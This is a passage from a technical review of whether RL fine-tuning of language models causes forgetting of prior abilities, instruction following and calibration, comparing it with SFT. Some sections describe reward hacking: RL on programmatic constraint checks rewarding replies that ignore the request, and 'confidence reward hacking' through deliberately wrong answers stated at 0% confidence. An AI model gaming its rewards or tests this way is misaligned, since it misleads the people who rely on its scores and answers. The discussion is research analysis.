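Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that whether RLHF lowered benchmark scores depended on model size. They trained models with between 13M and 52B parameters using RL without an SFT stage, and averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag. The smaller models' average accuracy fell much lower after training. The 13B and 52B models improved when the prompt contained no worked examples, and stayed about the same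 when it did. RLHF also lowered the scores of small models on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and raised those of large ones.

InstructGPT doesn't fit this pattern. PPO lowered the SQuADv2 scores of the 1.3B, 6B and 175B models by 10.8, 10.0 and 17.8 points, and the largest model also lost the most on each of the other four benchmarks in the table. The choice of benchmarks may explain part of the disagreement. Most of the benchmarks that Bai and colleagues used don't require free-form answers. TriviaQA does, and it was the only one on which their large models failed to improve. Bai and colleagues also point out that their preference data came from 52B models. The answers of much smaller models were unlike the data the reward model was trained on, and RL on those models was less stable, so the smaller models' losses may not be due to size itself.

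The InstructGPT results show that RL on a model's own answers can cause large losses, even with a KL penalty. But neither study shows that RL forgets more than SFT at the same gain, and Bai and colleagues had no SFT run to compare with.

### Training on old text during RL

The remedy in the table's last column was to add next-word prediction on GPT-3's original training text to the RL objective. Ouyang and colleagues maximize

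$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{original text}}\left[\ln \pi_\theta(z)\right].$$

The first expectation is the reward minus a KL penalty, where $\pi_0$ is the SFT model that PPO started from. The second is the pretraining objective, weighted by $\gamma$. They used $\gamma = 27.8$ and eight pretraining examples for each answer that the model wrote, which doubled the training time.

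This removed the loss on SQuADv2, QuAC and HellaSwag, and about three quarters of it on DROP and translation. It had little effect on how much people liked the answers. It helped less when the prompt contained no worked examples. The DROP score then fell from 27.5 to 13.1 with ordinary PPO and recovered only to 15.2. SFT alone scored 15.8, so much of this loss may not come from RL.

Mixing in old text also made PPO less sensitive to its learning rate. Without the old text, every 1.3B and 6B run with a learning rate above about $8\times10^{-6}$ diverged. This is another sign that RL tends to fail visibly at learning rates that SFT tolerates.

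The added term has the same form as the SFT loss, and its examples are off-policy. In this case, supervised training on off-policy data preserved prior abilities during RL because the data covered those abilities.

### What the KL penalty does

A simpler remedy would be to strengthen the KL penalty. Ouyang and colleagues tried this with the 1.3B model, penalizing divergence from the original GPT-3. They raised the coefficient $\beta$ from its usual 0.02 to as much as 2. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply.

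To see why, it helps to look at what the penalty charges for. In practice, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, training software often estimates it token by token:

$$\text{penalty at token } t \approx \beta\left[\ln \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \ln \pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

If a token's probability has risen from 0.20 to 0.25, the bracketed term is $\ln 1.25 \approx 0.22$, and with $\beta = 0.05$ the penalty is about 0.011. Small changes add up over long answers. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the bracketed terms sum to about 10 and the penalty is 0.5, half the reward for a right answer.

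The KL penalty applies only to changes in the model's answers to the training prompts. It doesn't increase if the model gets worse at translating French, unless translation is among those prompts. Luo and colleagues' bound has the same gap, since it guarantees retention only if KL is small on the old task's prompts. In the InstructGPT test, the penalty also had to undo any damage from the SFT stage, which is harder than preventing new damage.

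The coefficient determines how far a high reward can pull the model from where it started. Chen and colleagues give the distribution that maximizes reward minus penalty:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. With a right-or-wrong reward, this multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. Take the earlier example, in which the starting model gives correct answer A with probability 0.3, correct answer B with probability 0.1, and a wrong answer otherwise. With $\beta = 1$, the best achievable trade-off is right 64% of the time. With $\beta = 0.2$ it is right 99% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.05$ it is wrong only about 3 times in a billion. So at the usual values the penalty puts almost no limit on accuracy, though it can slow learning down.

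A and B keep their original ratio of 3 to 1 at every value of $\beta$ above zero. Without the penalty, any mixture of A and B earns the full reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the penalty implicitly selects one of these mixtures, the starting model's distribution with the wrong answers removed. The proof in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that RL amplifies every valid strategy also assumes a penalty, although a vanishingly small one. With no penalty, the same theory predicts a collapse onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start.

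Preference rewards, by contrast, rarely give two acceptable answers exactly the same score. If B scores 0.1 higher than A and $\beta = 0.02$, the formula multiplies the odds of B over A by $e^5 \approx 148$. The best achievable model would then give B about 98% of the time, even though A started three times as likely. Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation of why RL stays close to the starting model relies on all correct answers earning the same reward, so it doesn't carry over to RLHF.

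This makes forgetting under RLHF less surprising, but not inevitable. Bai and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.001, and the KL in their runs was typically below 100, so the penalty was typically below 0.1. On their reward scale, a difference of 0.1 between two answers means people would prefer the higher-scoring one 52.5% of the time. They suspected the penalty might be completely unnecessary, and their largest models kept their average benchmark scores even though it was so small.

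### Removing the penalty

Chen and colleagues tested whether the KL penalty explains why GRPO caused so little forgetting in their experiments. They repeated the runs with $\beta = 0$ instead of 0.05. The trade-off between gain and drop stayed about the same for every model and task except the Llama models trained on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions. Shenfeld and colleagues also found little forgetting without a penalty. RL with a checkable reward therefore doesn't usually need the penalty to retain prior abilities, but the penalty may help when the task is instruction following.

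Many recent RLVR recipes leave out the KL penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* cites two 2025 papers that advocate dropping it as too conservative for long chains of reasoning, where it can add up over thousands of tokens. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) sets it to zero because earlier work found that it can do harm when the reward is exact. By contrast, *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04, the coefficient used in *DeepSeekMath*, as an example of a common value. These examples don't show how common each practice is, but a 2026 "RLVR" result may come from training with or without the penalty, so it's worth checking which.

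Some researchers also leave the penalty out when the reward comes from a judge model, where its second purpose is to stop the model from exploiting the judge's mistakes. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested whether it does this by training an 8B Llama model on the scores of a 14B Qwen judge, with no penalty or with coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1. A stronger judge's evaluations showed similar exploitation in every case. The study doesn't measure forgetting, but its result is another reason not to treat the penalty as a general safeguard.

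### An RL run that may have forgotten more than SFT

The REINFORCE runs by Chen and colleagues may include a direct exception to RL's advantage over SFT in retaining prior abilities. When they trained the 7B Qwen model on IFEval, REINFORCE gained 5.7 points on the task and lost 2.9 points of prior ability, while SFT gained 24.2 and lost 5.6. REINFORCE therefore lost 0.51 points per point gained, more than twice SFT's 0.23.

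Nobody measured what SFT had lost when its gain was 5.7. If its losses grew in proportion to its gain, it would have lost 1.3 points, and REINFORCE would have done worse. SFT would have already lost 2.9 points only if 52% of its losses came in the first 24% of its learning. In Shenfeld and colleagues' chemistry and tool-use experiments, most of SFT's losses came late, and the same pattern here would make REINFORCE look even worse. But instruction following could be different, because a model might pick up the style of the example answers within a few updates and start failing tests that require another format well before it has learned much.

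The small gain also makes the ratio sensitive to random variation. In Joshi and colleagues' runs with the 8B Llama model, the gain from GRPO on MMLU had a standard deviation of 3.9 points between random seeds. If the REINFORCE gain varied as much, gains of 1.8 or 9.6 points would not be unusual. With the same 2.9-point drop, the ratio would then be 1.6 or 0.30, respectively.

The result was the opposite with the Llama model, where REINFORCE lost 0.43 points per point gained on the same task and SFT lost 1.10. GRPO also did far better than REINFORCE with the Qwen model. So even if the Qwen result is real, it's an exception for one RL algorithm on one model, and someone could avoid it by using GRPO. Measuring prior abilities at an early SFT checkpoint, when the model had gained about 6 points, would settle whether the Qwen result is real.

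Chen and colleagues conclude from these runs that REINFORCE forgets about as little as GRPO but learns less. The exception is IFEval, which is also where removing the KL penalty mattered for Llama. One possible reason is that IFEval's reward checks little of the answer. A program can verify that a reply has fewer than 50 words, but a vague reply of 40 words gets the same reward as a good one, so the reward doesn't prevent the rest of the model's writing from changing. No experiment has tested this explanation.

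### Longer training and replay

A model might also keep its prior abilities in a short RL run but lose them in a longer one. Bai and colleagues found that for much of RLHF training, the reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of KL(new‖start), so doubling the improvement in reward takes about four times the KL. If forgetting grows with KL, which is plausible but not well established for language models, gains in reward late in a long run would come with more forgetting than equal gains earlier.

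In a small test of longer training, Ouyang and colleagues doubled the 1.3B InstructGPT model's training from 256,000 answers to 512,000. They mixed in pretraining text and used three random seeds. On SQuADv2 and DROP, the model started out better than GPT-3 and ended slightly worse, so mixing in pretraining text didn't stop the decline. They didn't train an SFT model for longer to compare.

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, warn that prolonged RLVR without regularization makes models forget basic skills. Their experiments use vision-language models, so they are only indirect evidence about text models. In the main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B using GRPO with no KL penalty for 500 steps on mathematics and questions about images and charts. The model's scores rose on seven of nine benchmarks and fell on two. Its score fell from 65.1 to 57.6 on LISA, where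 the model has to locate the object that a description refers to, and by only 0.9 points on OCRBench v2, which tests reading text in images.

There was no SFT run for comparison, so this is an exception of type (c). It is also weak evidence about prolonged training, because the model saw only about 8,000 prompts, at 16 per step, while the GRPO models of Chen and colleagues saw 20,000 or more and forgot almost nothing. Something other than the length of training must explain the difference, such as the kind of model or how much the measured abilities differ from the training task. Phan and colleagues also tested published reasoning models, two of which scored only 47.3 and 42.7 on LISA. But such models often go through complicated training, so RL may not be responsible for the low scores.

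Their remedy, RECAP, resembles the one from 2022. It replays data for general skills during RL, and adjusts the weight of each training objective according to how fast its loss has been falling and how much it fluctuates. If $c_k$ is the average loss over the previous 10 steps divided by the average over the latest 10, and $i_k$ measures the fluctuation, then objective $k$ out of $K$ gets the weight

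$$\lambda_k = \frac{K\, e^{(c_k + i_k)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{(c_j + i_j)/T}}, \qquad T = 5.$$

The table compares this with simpler methods. MMMU-Pro and MathVerse test reasoning about images. "Equal replay" draws equally from each source of data without adjusting the weights.

| Training | LISA | OCRBench v2 | MMMU-Pro | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 39.5 | 25.6 | 26.3 |
| Reasoning only | 57.6 | 38.6 | 33.9 | 40.7 |
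| Equal replay | 65.2 | 38.1 | 31.9 | 36.1 |
| Equal replay with a KL penalty | 65.1 | 39.6 | 29.6 | 34.0 |
| RECAP | 67.2 | 39.7 | 34.2 | 40.8 |

Equal replay restored LISA but weakened reasoning somewhat. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 preserved text reading slightly better but reduced the gains on all seven other benchmarks. RECAP restored both damaged abilities and kept the full reasoning gains.

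It's less clear that the adjusted weights explain RECAP's lead over equal replay. After about 100 steps, most objectives had a $c_k$ near 1. The fluctuation was about 0.3 for reasoning accuracy and about 0 for the formatting reward. With $T = 5$, reasoning accuracy then gets only $e^{0.06}$ times the weight of formatting, or about 6% more. A lead of 4.7 points on MathVerse is surprisingly large for such a small change in weights, and is worth checking with several random seeds.

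The replayed data also closely matched the abilities that had suffered. One source, RefCOCO, tests locating objects from descriptions, much as LISA does, and another consists of questions about text in images. Developers who know in advance which abilities RL will damage can include data for them, but these results don't show whether replay would protect an ability that the data doesn't cover.

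## Instruction following after reasoning training

Several studies from 2025 found that models trained to reason at length often fail to follow simple instructions about their answers, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Developers train models to reason by SFT on long worked solutions, by RLVR on problems with known answers, or by SFT and then RLVR. Researchers have blamed all three approaches, but the evidence that RLVR causes the problem is much weaker than the evidence that SFT does.

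### How programs score instruction following

IFEval has 541 prompts with constraints that a program can check. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MathIF, a similar test built from mathematics problems. Its 420 prompts range from school word problems to competition problems and are divided equally among those with one, two and three constraints. The constraints concern the answer's length, wording or language, format, or how it begins and ends.

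For a prompt with $n$ constraints, let $I_i$ be 1 if the answer meets constraint $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\text{hard accuracy} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} I_i, \qquad \text{soft accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i,$$

and the benchmark scores are averages over all prompts. An answer that meets two of three constraints scores 0 on hard accuracy and 0.67 on soft accuracy. Hard accuracy falls quickly as constraints accumulate. If a model met each constraint with probability 0.67, independently of the others, its hard accuracy on prompts with three constraints would be only 0.30.

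Neither score depends on whether the mathematics is right, so an answer can meet every constraint and still be useless. According to *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), people can mistake a high score on such benchmarks for strong instruction following even when the responses fail to answer the request. RL that uses these checks as its reward can likewise reward responses that fail to answer the request.

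### SFT and RL from the same starting models

Fu and colleagues trained four Qwen base models, none of them instruction-tuned, on DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, the reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote the example answers, and the researchers kept about 18,000 that were correct and not too long. For RL, they used GRPO with a reward for correct answers, starting from either the base model or the SFT model. Another version of RL from the base model added a 0.1 bonus for marking off the reasoning from the answer. The last column of the table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

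| Starting model | Training | Hard accuracy | Soft accuracy | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None | 10.0 | 27.3 | 1.2 |
| | SFT | 7.9 | 22.7 | 4.2 |
| | SFT, then RL | 7.9 | 20.4 | 12.5 |
| | RL | 9.5 | 24.0 | 14.6 |
| | RL with format bonus | 11.0 | 28.5 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 16.0 | 33.1 | 13.6 |
| | SFT | 7.9 | 21.0 | 23.1 |
| | SFT, then RL | 7.6 | 21.1 | 32.8 |
| | RL | 10.5 | 27.3 | 28.4 |
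| | RL with format bonus | 14.5 | 32.5 | 24.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | None | 9.3 | 23.3 | 18.9 |
| | SFT | 7.9 | 21.0 | 14.4 |
| | SFT, then RL | 7.1 | 20.6 | 24.7 |
| | RL | 8.3 | 21.3 | 24.9 |
| | RL with format bonus | 7.6 | 20.1 | 23.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | None | 9.8 | 23.5 | 20.7 |
| | SFT | 8.1 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| | SFT, then RL | 8.6 | 21.0 | 40.7 |
| | RL | 7.9 | 22.6 | 32.6 |
| | RL with format bonus | 7.9 | 21.8 | 32.7 |

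RL reduced instruction following less than SFT did in both general-purpose models. The clearest case is Qwen2.5-7B, whose hard accuracy fell by 8.1 points after SFT and 5.5 after RL. With the format bonus, RL reduced it by only 1.4 points, about a sixth of the loss from SFT. That comparison is nearly matched, since mathematics scores rose by 11.2 points with RL and 9.5 with SFT. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, hard accuracy fell by 0.5 points after RL and 2.1 after SFT, even though RL improved mathematics far more.

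The two mathematics models lost about as much instruction-following accuracy after RL as after SFT. Qwen2.5-Math-7B met every constraint on 41 prompts before training, 34 after SFT and 33 after RL. These results match an exception of type (a), in which RL causes as much forgetting as SFT, but they are too close for the test to distinguish. Each prompt accounts for 0.24 percentage points of accuracy, and the standard error is about 1.3 points when accuracy is near 8%.

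Hard accuracy also had little room to fall in the mathematics models, because a model that starts at 9% or 10% can't lose many points, whichever method trains it. Of the 16 trained models in the table, 12 have a hard accuracy between 7.1% and 8.6%, which may be roughly what a model scores when it meets constraints by accident. For example, a short answer stays within a 500-word limit even if the limit had no effect on it.

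SFT followed by RL reduced instruction following about as much as SFT alone. The RL stage raised mathematics scores by 8 to 12 points and changed hard accuracy by at most 0.7 points. RL therefore did little further damage, though the apparent floor in accuracy may have hidden some. It also didn't repair the damage from SFT, which could explain the results of Rojas Nunez and colleagues, whose RL run started from an SFT model.

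### Reasoning length and repeated instructions

Fu and colleagues suspect that long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the answer. When they sorted several models' responses by reasoning length, accuracy on the constraints fell as length increased. This is weak evidence by itself, because difficult problems lead to longer reasoning and may also distract from the constraints. Qwen3-32B had a hard accuracy of 73.3% on school problems and 18.3% on AIME competition problems.

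A better test kept the problems and the weights the same. Whenever a 1.5B model was about to stop reasoning, the researchers added the word "Wait" to make it continue. Its soft accuracy on school problems fell steadily as the number of forced continuations rose from two to eight.

They also trained this model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with RL under different limits on response length. A correct answer earned no reward if the response exceeded the limit.

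| Limit during RL (tokens) | Hard accuracy | Soft accuracy | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.1 | 36.6 | 36.1 |
| About 1,000 | 19.1 | 39.9 | 28.7 |
| About 2,000 | 16.4 | 36.8 | 36.3 |
| About 4,000 | 16.9 | 35.9 | 40.0 |
| About 8,000 | 14.3 | 34.1 | 39.8 |

The tightest token limit improved instruction following but lowered the mathematics score by 7.4 points, while the loosest improved mathematics but worsened instruction following. A limit of 4,000 tokens seems to have been the best compromise, because it improved mathematics as much as the 8,000-token limit did with almost no loss of hard accuracy. However, hard accuracy varied by only 20 prompts across all the limits, so the exact ordering may not be reliable.

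Repeating the instruction at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's hard accuracy from 43.8% to 59.3%, but its mathematics accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B's soft accuracy rose by less than a point, while its mathematics accuracy fell from 51.9% to 30.0%. Repeating the instruction didn't change the weights, so Qwen3-32B, at least, must have been able to meet the constraints in many of the cases it originally failed.

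### Why a ranking of models doesn't show forgetting

MathIF is best known for its ranking of 23 reasoning models, in which even the best, Qwen3-14B, had a hard accuracy of only 50.7%. The ranking has no scores from before reasoning training, and some of the models were never good at following instructions, so the low scores don't show that the training made the models worse at it.

Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, for example, scored 13.6%, and Qwen2.5-1.5B-SimpleRL-Zoo scored 9.1%. Their developers applied RL directly to base models, which scored 16.0% and 10.0% in the controlled experiment. So RL probably lowered their scores by only about 2.4 points and 1 point, and they ranked low mostly because their base models already scored low.

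Training recipes also differ in ways unrelated to the choice between SFT and RL. Both s1-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B belong to the Qwen2.5 family and had only SFT as reasoning training, yet one scored 21.0% and the other 42.6%. Because two SFT models can differ this much, it is hard to learn anything about RL by comparing entries in the ranking.

Fu and colleagues report IFEval scores from before and after reasoning training for three large models. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 90.4%, and the DeepSeek reasoning model built from it scored 78.7%. The other two reasoning models, s1-32B and OlympicCoder-32B, each scored about 23 points below the model it was built from. All three were trained to reason only with SFT, so these substantial losses aren't evidence against RL.

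### Changed weights or reasoning before the answer?

A reasoning model may do worse on IFEval because training changed what it can do, or because it now reasons before answering and loses track of the instruction. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu et al., 2025) measured the effect of reasoning alone by giving each model the same prompts with and without a request to think step by step, and scoring only the final answers.

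IFEval accuracy fell in 13 of 14 models, usually by 3 to 9 points. Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%. Mixtral was the exception, rising from 53.0% to 56.4%. Reasoning tended to help with structural requirements, such as valid JSON, and with unusual rules about wording. It tended to hurt when the model focused on planning the content and missed a simple limit, or added a helpful explanation that broke a rule.

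To look for a cause, Li and colleagues measured how much attention a model gives to the words of the constraints while it writes its answer. Attention was usually lower after reasoning, and the drop was larger on average when reasoning had made the answer worse. Some of the drop is automatic, because the attention at each step adds up to one and a long stretch of reasoning leaves less for every earlier word. But that doesn't obviously explain why the drop was larger when the answer got worse.

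They also found almost no relationship between the length of the reasoning and its effect on instruction following, which seems to conflict with the MathIF results. The correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.15. But the two most negative correlations on IFEval, −0.18 and −0.16, came from the two DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which had learned to reason at length. So length may matter more in models like these than in ordinary models asked to think, though even there it explains only about 3% of the variation.

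Reasoning alone could therefore account for a good part of the IFEval losses after SFT, about 12 to 23 points in the three large models, but probably not all. The lower score counts as forgetting either way, but the remedies differ. If reasoning is the problem, a developer can turn it off for simple requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy recovered from 59.0% to 69.7% when a trained classifier decided whether the model should reason. Separating the two causes would require testing both the starting model and the trained model, each with and without reasoning.

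Models follow instructions about their reasoning much less often than instructions about their main response. Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*, gave six open reasoning models 300 questions with instructions such as to reason in French or without commas. On average, the models complied in 15.6% of their reasoning traces, and 57.3% of the time when the same instructions applied to the main response. No model produced reasoning in the requested JSON format or entirely in capital letters. Kwon and colleagues suggest that RLVR may be responsible, because it gives little weight to the reasoning traces. That's plausible, but they didn't test any model before and after RL. Also, a starting model that doesn't write separate reasoning can't forget how to follow instructions about it.

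### RL runs that left instruction following almost unchanged

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, October 2026) compared 11 RL models with the models they started from. All the starting models were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models, which DeepSeek had made by SFT on the output of its large reasoning model R1. IFEval accuracy fell by only 0.2 points on average, with individual changes between −3.5 and +6.5.

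The results differ slightly by model size. The eight 1.5B models improved by 0.6 points on average, while all three 7B models got worse, by an average of 2.4 points. The three 7B declines are less consistent than they look, because they are all measured from the same starting score. If that score were two points too high, which is about one standard error, all three models would appear to have lost ability.

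In the same study, SFT reduced instruction following far more than RL did. Eight models that had learned mathematical reasoning by SFT fell from an average of 71.3% to 52.7% on IFEval, and eight programming models fell from 75.0% to 45.1%. But the comparison is uneven because the SFT models started from instruction-tuned models that answered directly, whereas the RL models started from models that already reasoned at length and scored only 36.8% or 58.8%. If learning to reason at length causes most of the loss, DeepSeek's SFT had already caused it before RL began. The MathIF experiment fits this explanation, since RL after SFT barely changed hard accuracy there either.

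The choice of test matters too. One of the 11 models, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, scored 2.2 points higher than its starting model on IFEval but 2.6 points lower on MathIF. Both changes could be due to chance, or RL on mathematics may make a model more likely to fail to follow instructions only when it is solving a mathematics problem.

In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) found little sign that RL on mathematics weakened instruction following in Qwen3-8B-Base. After training, the share of correct answers on MathIF problems rose from 35.9% to 47.2%, while the share meeting all constraints went from 25.0% to 25.3%. Compliance on ReasonIF went from 23.9% to 23.5%. Average success on IFEval rose by 6.5 points, but the share of prompts the model could satisfy at least once in 32 tries fell by 9.8 points. The study had one training run per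 setting and no SFT run for comparison.

Hübotter and colleagues tested both GRPO and SFT in their programming experiment, and GRPO lost slightly more on IFEval. The difference is only about eight prompts, so it isn't strong evidence that SFT is better.

All of these RL comparisons use small models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. As of early December 2026, no published study seems to compare instruction following before and after reasoning training in the strongest current models.

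### Restoring the ability

RL can also improve instruction following in a model that already reasons. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Trade-off*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with GRPO on prompts with up to five constraints. A program checked constraints such as JSON format, and a small reward model scored others, such as imitating an author's style. They added about 6,400 mathematics and science questions to the training data to preserve the model's reasoning.

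IFEval accuracy rose from 61.7% to 71.7%. AIME accuracy fell from 51.2% to 49.9% on the 2024 exam and from 38.7% to 36.0% on the 2025 exam. Each exam has 30 problems, so even the larger drop is less than one problem. The average over six benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge stayed at 52.0%, which suggests that little of either was lost.

Wei and colleagues found a much larger loss when they trained models with RL on mathematics and then with RL on constraints alone. Mathematics accuracy fell sharply in the second stage. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.12 prevented most of the loss but also gave the smallest improvement in instruction following. Ren and colleagues' model may have fared better because its training data included mathematics questions, much as replay protected other abilities during RL.

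RL can sometimes improve mathematical accuracy without mathematics data. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), RL on instruction-following prompts alone raised Command R7B's accuracy by 2.0 to 2.6 points on MATH500 and by 3.7 to 4.3 points on the 2024 AIME. A language model assigned the reward using a checklist. Unlike a program that only checks constraints, such a judge may be able to penalize responses that ignore the question.

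Wei and colleagues found that part of the loss in mathematics occurred because, after RL on constraints, the models tended to state an answer immediately instead of working it out. When the researchers forced the response to open with a derivation, the models solved more of the problems at least once in 32 tries. The training had evidently left some of the mathematical ability intact but made the models less likely to use it.

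Tang and colleagues avoid further training. The SFT model answers the prompt, and the starting model (the same model before SFT) then writes the final response using that answer. On MathIF, this raised hard accuracy from the SFT models' 21.3% to 45.8%, close to the starting models' 50.1%. Mathematics accuracy fell slightly, from 65.0% to 64.0%. However, every request needs two models.

Teaching a model to follow instructions in its reasoning seems to lower accuracy more. Kwon and colleagues used SFT on 238 examples to raise the compliance of GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning traces from 11% to 27%, while the model's accuracy on the questions fell from 77% to 73%. With about 950 examples, compliance reached 44% and accuracy fell to 68%.

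## Calibration: whether confidence matches accuracy

Benchmarks of mathematics or instruction following score only the answers, so a model could keep its scores and still get worse at indicating which answers to trust. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Researchers have suspected that RL damages calibration since at least OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023). *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites that report for the claim that standard RL objectives often erode calibration.

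### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\, \big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 of them right, then gives 40 answers with 50% confidence and gets 20 right. The first bin is off by 0.15 and the second is exact, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

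A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence has an ECE of zero. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It would be 0.24 for the model above, and 0 for a model that gave every right answer 100% confidence and every wrong one 0%. AUROC measures only how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, so assigning confidence at random gives 0.5.

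ECE also depends on accuracy. A model that always assigns 100% confidence to its answers has an ECE equal to its error rate. If training raises its accuracy from 40% to 63%, its ECE falls from 0.60 to 0.37, even though its confidence is unchanged.

Researchers measure confidence in three ways: the confidence score a model outputs when prompted for one, the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer, and how often it gives the same answer when a question is repeated. During training, one of these measures can rise while another falls.

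Token probabilities are especially hard to interpret when a model reasons before answering. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning of three Qwen3 models with reasoning that came from another question and supported a different answer. The models switched to that answer at least 92% of the time and still gave it a probability close to 1. The probability of the final token seems to reflect how clearly the reasoning points to an answer, not how likely the answer is to be right.

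### What a right-or-wrong reward leaves out

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly and must also state its confidence. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is 0.6 whether the model states 60% or 100%. The reward therefore favors neither accurate nor exaggerated confidence, but stated confidence can still change as a side effect of other changes to the weights.

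Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts a Brier penalty. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = z - (q - z)^2.$$

Stating 60% now has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, which leaves an expected reward of 0.36. Stating 100% has an expected penalty of 0.4, which leaves 0.20. In general, a model with probability $p$ of being right maximizes its expected reward by stating $p$, which gives $p^2$. This increases with $p$, so the reward also encourages giving the answer most likely to be right.

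Some other rewards for honest confidence also reward wrong answers. With the Brier penalty alone, honestly stating 60% confidence has an expected reward of −0.24, while deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They prove that adding a reward of 1 for correctness prevents it only if the weight on the Brier penalty is at most 1. The same correctness reward doesn't prevent it with a logarithmic penalty that has a weight of 1, because an honest 60% then has an expected reward of about −0.07, which is still less than 0.

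### Stated confidence before and after RL

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO with no KL penalty. One set of runs used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the needed paragraphs so that the model would sometimes have good reason to be unsure. Another set used mathematics problems. The table compares ordinary RLVR with RLCR.

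| Training task | Tested on | Accuracy: base | Accuracy: RLVR | ECE: base | ECE: RLVR | ECE: RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7% | 63.0% | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.3% | 53.9% | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 56.1% | 72.9% | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other datasets | 47.8% | 52.5% | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

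RLVR lowered ECE on HotpotQA, the training task, and raised it on the six other datasets. The improvement on HotpotQA is misleading, because a model that was right 63.0% of the time and always stated 100% confidence would have exactly the reported ECE of 0.37. The ECE of 0.46 on the other datasets also matches what a model would get by always stating 100% confidence. AUROC was 0.50 both on HotpotQA and on the other datasets, so the model's stated confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

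This loss was fairly small because the base model was already badly calibrated, with an AUROC of only 0.54. Part of it may also be reversible without further training. When the prompt told the RLVR model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a number, its ECE on the other datasets fell from 0.46 to 0.39, close to the base model's 0.40. The RLVR model had never stated its confidence during training, which may have made it less likely to analyze its uncertainty without being told to.

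Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found the same pattern in Qwen3-8B. After RLVR on mathematics, ECE fell from 0.344 to 0.315 on eight mathematics benchmarks and rose from 0.469 to 0.515 on eight others. Accuracy on the second eight fell by 1.5 points, which could explain about a third of the rise in ECE. The model probably also became more confident.

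Neither study includes ordinary SFT on the same task, so these are exceptions of type (c). They show that RLVR can worsen calibration outside the training task, but not that it does so more than SFT does.

### Growing confidence during training

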